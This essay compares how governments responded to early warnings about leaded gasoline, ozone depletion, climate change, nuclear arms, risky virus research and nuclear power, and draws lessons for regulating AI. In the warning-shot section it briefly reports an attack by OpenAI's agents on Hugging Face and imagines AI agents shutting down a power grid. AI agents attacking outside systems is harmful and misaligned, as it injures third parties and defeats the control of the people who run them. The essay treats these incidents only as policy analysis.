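In 1922, a chemistry professor named Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service about a lead compound that General Motors wanted to add to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. He thought lead dust would hang over busy streets and become a "serious menace to the public health", as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered this. Thomas Midgley, its chief chemist, replied that the average street would probably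 be free of lead, though he admitted he had no experimental data.

Two years later, the additive killed about a dozen workers at the plants that made it and gave many others hallucinations. Newspapers ran dramatic headlines, and New York State banned sales. In May 1925, the Surgeon General held a conference that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would be so gradual that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed. A committee then spent seven months studying 252 people, including drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might be harmful and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the research on the additive.

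Cars could have run without leaded gasoline in 1925, because alcohol also prevents knocking. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on fuel that was 30% alcohol. He thought farm waste could supply enough alcohol for the whole country, but at a cost of $2 a gallon. After General Motors invested in lead, he and his boss told the public that there was no alternative.

The case of Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, shows how hard it is to tell people's motives apart. He told the conference that leaded gasoline was safe. A week earlier, he had written privately that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to stop the public from using it. He was a paid consultant to the company that sold the additive, but he also argued that progress could not continue under such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations", an argument Ellen Marsh might make about China.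 His behavior is consistent with financial interest, with keeping quiet about his doubts, and with sincere disagreement.

The industry controlled the evidence until 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson published findings that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Patterson refused research money from the additive's makers and then lost two long-standing contracts. The decisive pressure to reduce lead came partly from business. In 1970, General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to meet a new clean air law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction in lead in 1973. An industry advertisement claimed that this would waste a million barrels of oil a day, about 33 times the EPA's estimate. The companies sued, won at first and lost on appeal in 1976.

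In 1985, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the lead permitted in gasoline by a further 90%, which it expected to save about $6 billion by 1992 (EPA 1985). The EPA reviewed 15 of its own economic analyses and found that the recommendation for much stricter lead limits had added more net benefit than any other. Poorer countries took much longer to stop using leaded gasoline. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, and Algeria, the last, stopped in July 2021, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP cites an estimate that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

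Needleman is not a neutral historian, since he studied lead in children and the industry attacked him for years, but much of his case rests on the companies' own letters. The neglect that followed the 1926 decision was a clearer political failure than the decision itself. Officials had little evidence of harm to the public in 1926, but they had no good excuse for leaving the search for such evidence to the companies selling the product.

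### Ozone

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upward and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1971, scientists had estimated that losing 1% of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory "purely speculative". But American consumers soon halved their purchases of sprays, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

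The ban on CFC aerosols was easy because pump sprays were a cheap substitute. Progress then stopped for several years. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no ready replacement for CFCs, the Reagan administration disliked regulation, and European governments, especially Britain's, protected their own producers. In 1985, scientists reported a huge seasonal "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol committed rich countries to halve CFC use by 1998, and a 1990 amendment turned this into a complete phase-out.

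The United States stood to gain from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country did, so it didn't face the prisoner's dilemma that economists often see in global pollution. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths up to 2165. If the United States had made the cuts alone, its benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, or 65 times the cost. But acting alone would mainly have delayed the loss of ozone. The loss would have been 10.4% instead of 15.7% by 2050, and 49% instead of 50% by 2100.

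People disagree about whether industry accepted the 1987 Montreal Protocol because it already had substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested this explanation by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes. Both counts were low and flat until 1987. Afterward, patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500% relative to a comparison group of industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%, respectively. Patenting grew gradually after the treaty, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them.

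Both accounts can be partly right. Chemists knew which molecules to try, but not how to make them cheaply or use them safely in millions of machines. Manufacturers had dropped their research around 1981, when they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no regulation coming. The treaty gave them a reason to resume that research.

The small number of CFC producers also made it easier to agree on the Montreal Protocol. DuPont had about a quarter of the world market. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont supported international rules partly because CFCs were becoming less profitable and a global phase-out would create a market for more profitable chemicals. The treaty also made refusing to join expensive, because it restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and raised the prospect of a ban on products made with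 them. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and financial help.

President Reagan approved the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals over the objections of some of his own officials. He had twice had skin cancer removed, and some observers think this influenced him. But his economic advisers had also told him that the benefits far exceeded the costs, so he might well have approved it without that personal history.

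Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, calls the Montreal Protocol a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers. He contrasts the CFC phase-out with the delayed phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide. Both chemicals damage the ozone layer and are covered by the same treaty, so the contrast is good evidence that the interests of producers and users matter a great deal.

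The ozone layer is recovering. The World Meteorological Organization (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but extreme weather may be slowing the recovery, according to Kovac's *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (2026).

### Climate change

A scientific paper estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide as early as 1896. A more reasonable date from which to measure governments' delay in responding is 1979, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the gas in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C. Counting from 1896 would add 83 years to the delay.

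Governments signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, ten years after Montreal. This time, influential studies suggested that the United States would lose more than it gained even if every country complied, and senators opposed the deal 95–0. Sunstein thinks this difference in perceived costs and benefits largely explains why Montreal worked and Kyoto struggled. Daniel Magraw replies that Sunstein's comparison plays down other differences between ozone depletion and climate change and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis.

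For years, most scholars thought that countries did too little about climate change because each hoped to benefit from the others' efforts. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, reviewed 72 articles from 21 journals and found that researchers have turned to conflicts within countries between people who would gain from cleaner energy and people who would lose. Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, find only weak evidence for the older view.

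One study in the review found that firms outside the highest-emitting industries do most of the lobbying against climate policy in the United States, because they supply those industries or buy from them. Compensation can win over people who lose from climate policy. In Spain, a deal that compensated coal workers won the government votes among them. Drivers affected by a ban on polluting cars in Milan, who got no compensation, moved toward a populist party.

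Something similar could happen with AI, because limits on development would hurt chip makers, builders, electricity companies and towns that tax data centers, as well as the developers. If these domestic losers are the main obstacle, towns like those in Marsh's district might need replacement tax revenue more than a treaty with China. But competition between countries is probably a bigger obstacle for AI than for climate, because a lead in superintelligence might give one country power over the others, which cheap coal doesn't.

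Sprinz and Tørstad also emphasize time inconsistency, which arises when the plan that looks best today will no longer look best when it has to be carried out. A government might promise to halt any AI model that crosses a certain danger level, then hesitate when the model is worth billions and an election is near. Companies that expect this hesitation will ignore the promise. Many countries solved a similar problem with inflation by giving independent central banks control of interest rates. But governments have rarely given up so much control over climate policy, and even the European Union has never created a comparable climate regulator.

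Countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, 36 years after the academy's report. Warming might stay just below 2°C if countries fully carried out their long-term plans, but the agreement has no strong means of enforcing those plans. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026. Climate policy is a partial success at best, and its supporters have had to win many of the same arguments again after elections.

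### Nuclear arms

In 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning helped start the American bomb project, which shows that a government that believes a warning about a technology may speed up its development instead of restraining it.

In June 1945, scientists working on the Manhattan Project told the US government that using the bomb could start an arms race unless countries agreed to international control. A year later, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would manage dangerous atomic work everywhere and inspect every country, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The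 plan had effectively failed by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Governments agreed to limit nuclear testing only after the danger had become visible. In 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. Within ten months, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Much of the preparation was already done, because negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958.

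The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests. Other countries could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need. The United States carried out more tests after signing than before. The treaty removed most of the fallout but did little to slow the arms race, which suggests that rivals are most willing to ban activities they can monitor from outside and can most easily do without.

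In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and only nine countries have them today. The treaty is one reason, and American protection of its allies is another. It helped that the strongest countries could enforce the treaty on others while keeping their own weapons. Limits on the strongest countries' own weapons have been less durable. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

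### Pandemics and risky virus research

In 2011, two research teams reported that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, and other scientists warned that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic. These experiments were gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. Evans and Muldoon (2021) point out that such research ranges from experiments on benign bacteria to experiments on viruses that could cause a pandemic, so banning all of it would stop a good deal of useful science.

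The first American policy, in 2011, covered only influenza. After several laboratory accidents in 2014, the government paused funding for some work on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in 2017, just over two years before COVID-19 appeared, and reviewed projects one by one after that.

Nate Soares treated the pandemic as a rehearsal for AI. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, recalls advising people in 2021 to make governments "sane around biorisk" as practice. His argument runs roughly as follows:

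1. COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so it was about as strong a warning as anyone could expect.
2. Banning risky virus research should be easy, because governments often pay for it and only a few researchers would lose.
3. Two years later, the world was nowhere near a ban, despite real efforts to get one.
4. Restraining AI is much harder, because enormous economic forces favor it and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.
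5. So a warning shot from AI probably won't produce a sensible response either.

One reader who replied to Soares listed cases in which governments did act on a threat, including the response to the September 11 attacks, the work to fix the Y2K computer bug, the tracking of asteroids and the American program to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. Others said that COVID-19 was only one case, and that a government can be good at a hard task and bad at an easier one. A reader in Britain had found it surprisingly easy to influence policy there. Another said that campaigners normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years, and cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped win Medicare the power to negotiate drug prices. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any on the list, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

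The argument's first step is also weak, because nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. If it came from animals, the pandemic was not a warning about virus research, and the lack of a research ban is less surprising. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing in 2022, *Revisiting Gain of Function Research*, but Congress passed no general ban.

Events since then have partly contradicted Soares. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new policy, and to end funding for such research in countries such as China. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began. It is not a worldwide ban, and a later president can revoke it.

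Since COVID-19, the United States has tightened rules on research but weakened its defenses against the next outbreak. According to one reply to Soares, Biden's main spending bill originally included $30 billion for preparedness, but the money was cut during negotiations, apparently because too few voters were demanding it. In August 2025, the US health department began canceling 22 vaccine projects that used mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. That year, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement but postponed its most disputed part, on sharing virus samples and vaccines. The United States left the organization in January 2026.

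### When a warning shot works

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that an incident is more likely to produce action if it comes early enough to matter, makes a strong impression, happens suddenly and surprises people. The ozone hole and the Cuban missile crisis mostly fit this description. The factory deaths of 1924 also mostly fit, but they led only to a brief interruption in sales.

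In 1924, people disagreed about what the deaths showed. The industry blamed careless workers and said the deaths had no bearing on drivers' safety, and no independent data existed to refute this. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says the same thing has already happened with AI, where several incidents had little effect because even experts disagreed about what was going on.

Preparation also seems to matter. Negotiators were discussing a test ban before the missile crisis, and talks about CFCs were under way before the ozone hole appeared. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is working out what to do after an AI incident. A draft law that defines a serious incident, names the agency in charge and sets out its powers would be useful within days of an accident, when officials have no time to write one.

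A shock can also push governments in the wrong direction. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the budget of America's National Science Foundation tripled within two years, according to *Warning shots*. This quick response sped up a race with the Soviet Union. If Chinese AI agents shut down an American power grid, Congress might spend more on stronger American agents before it considered limiting either country's agents.

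One reader of Soares's essay mentioned a forecasting market that in 2022 gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk from AI more seriously by 2028. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face may have been such an event, but it injured nobody, and the federal government has so far responded with voluntary measures.

### Nuclear power

Fear of nuclear power may have caused more deaths than nuclear power itself. In 1957, a US government study estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Congress responded by limiting the industry's liability, and regulators gradually tightened safety rules. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Researchers could not clearly detect any deaths from the accident, but it led to stricter rules and expensive changes to plants.

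By common estimates that include the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, coal has killed hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power, mainly through air pollution. After Fukushima in 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel reversed her nuclear policy within days and shut Germany's oldest reactors. The country's last reactors closed in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power.

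Nuclear regulation has the opposite problem from flood defenses. Voters notice a reactor accident but can't identify the people who would have avoided lung disease if a reactor had replaced a coal plant. People blame a regulator for an accident at a reactor it approved, but not for the smoke from a coal plant that ran in place of a reactor. These incentives favor rules that are too strict.

Both fear and economics help explain the nuclear industry's decline. American orders for new reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. Two recent reactors in Georgia opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because the builders had so little experience. Strict rules may be part of the reason for the industry's good safety record. The reactor at Chernobyl had a dangerous design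 and lacked the strong containment building that Western regulators required.

In 2024, Congress told the American nuclear regulator not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. The Senate vote was 88–2, but it came 45 years after the Three Mile Island accident. If AI rules turn out to be too strict, correcting them could take decades too. That is a reason to give new rules an expiry date or a scheduled review, though an expiry date also gives lobbyists a chance to end a rule that works.

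### Comparing the cases

| Case | First credible warning | Binding action (years after the warning) | Who stood to lose | Cost of acting | Public attention | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1922 | US reduction ordered in 1973 (51); worldwide end in 2021 (99) | Car, oil and chemical companies | Moderate, with alternatives available | High in 1924, then low for 40 years | Health officials left research to industry |
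| Ozone | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 (13) | A few chemical companies, some of which later gained | Low compared with the benefits | High in the 1970s and again after 1985 | Reagan overruled some of his officials |
| Climate change | 1979 | Paris Agreement, 2015 (36), partial | Fossil fuel companies and many firms and workers connected with them | High | Rises and falls | US policy reversed with new presidents |
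| Nuclear arms | 1945 | Test ban, 1963 (18); Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 (25) | Armed forces, and countries that wanted the bomb | Low for tests in the air, high for disarmament | High because of fallout and Cuba | Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a deal |
| Risky virus research | 2011 | US funding pauses in 2014 (3) and 2025 (14), both partial | A few research groups | Low, but some useful research stops | High after 2020 | Trump acted by executive order |
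| Nuclear power | 1957 | Steadily stricter rules, especially after 1979 (22) | Power companies, and people who breathe coal smoke | High where coal filled the gap | High after each accident | Merkel reversed her policy within days |

In the table, governments sometimes acted without a disaster. They signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had shown that ozone loss had killed people. Public alarm was high in 1924, but it wasn't enough to bring about action. Action came fastest where the powerful parties could easily give something up, as with spray cans and atmospheric nuclear tests.

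Six cases can't establish which condition matters most. The ozone case had cheap first steps, few producers, a frightening harm, trade penalties and a willing president, so it fits almost any theory. Comparisons within a case are more informative because more of the conditions are the same. One treaty covered both CFCs and methyl bromide, and the same two rivals negotiated over atmospheric and underground nuclear tests. In both comparisons, governments moved faster to restrict what powerful interests could more easily do without.

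The choice of cases matters too. Suppose experts give governments 100 serious warnings, and 20 are right. Governments act in time on 12 of the 20 and too late on the other eight. They also waste money on 30 of the 80 false alarms. A book about ignored warnings would cover only the eight late responses, so its readers would conclude that experts are always right and governments always act too late.

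Needleman and Gee mention that the European Environment Agency, which published their chapter, had warned three times since 2007 that mobile phones might cause head cancers. Those warnings may have been a false alarm, since a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between phones and brain cancer. This doesn't weaken the historians' judgment about lead, but anyone who had used lead as a reason to restrict phones would probably have been mistaken.

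### How AI differs

AI is developing faster than any of these technologies did. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the ozone warning, which is longer than OpenAI has existed. Governments could also improve the ozone treaty in stages, because each year's delay did limited damage, but they may not be able to correct a mistake about superintelligence.

Secrecy is also a bigger problem for AI than it was for ozone or fallout. Anyone with the right instruments could measure those, but outsiders can't see what an AI company's unreleased models do. In this respect, AI resembles lead between 1926 and 1965, when the industry controlled the research. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators, which partly remedies the problem, but the companies can still redact some of what the evaluators publish.

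AI is also far more valuable to its makers than CFCs were to DuPont. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in a reply to Soares, says that nuclear bombs did not "produce streams of gold" with the risk of setting fire to the atmosphere if someone turned the flow up too far. A slightly more powerful AI, he argues, is usually more profitable, and nobody knows in advance which increase will be too much. Superintelligence also has no known safe substitute. After Montreal, chemists knew which molecules to try, but researchers don't yet know how to make superintelligence safe. A binding rule might still encourage more safety research, as the treaty encouraged research on refrigerants, but it can't guarantee a solution.

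Experts also disagree more about AI than they did about ozone by the late 1980s. Yet governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, six months before scientists attributed the ozone hole to CFCs. They acted despite the uncertainty because the first steps were cheap and the worst possible outcome was terrible. The same reasoning supports cheap first steps on AI, such as audits and incident reports, much more strongly than it supports a long worldwide pause.

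AI may be easier to regulate in one respect, because a handful of companies build the strongest models and several of their leaders are already asking for rules. DuPont, by contrast, took 12 years to support international limits on CFCs. This advantage may not last, because the best freely downloadable models are only some months behind. Unlike chemical plants, these models can be copied by anyone.
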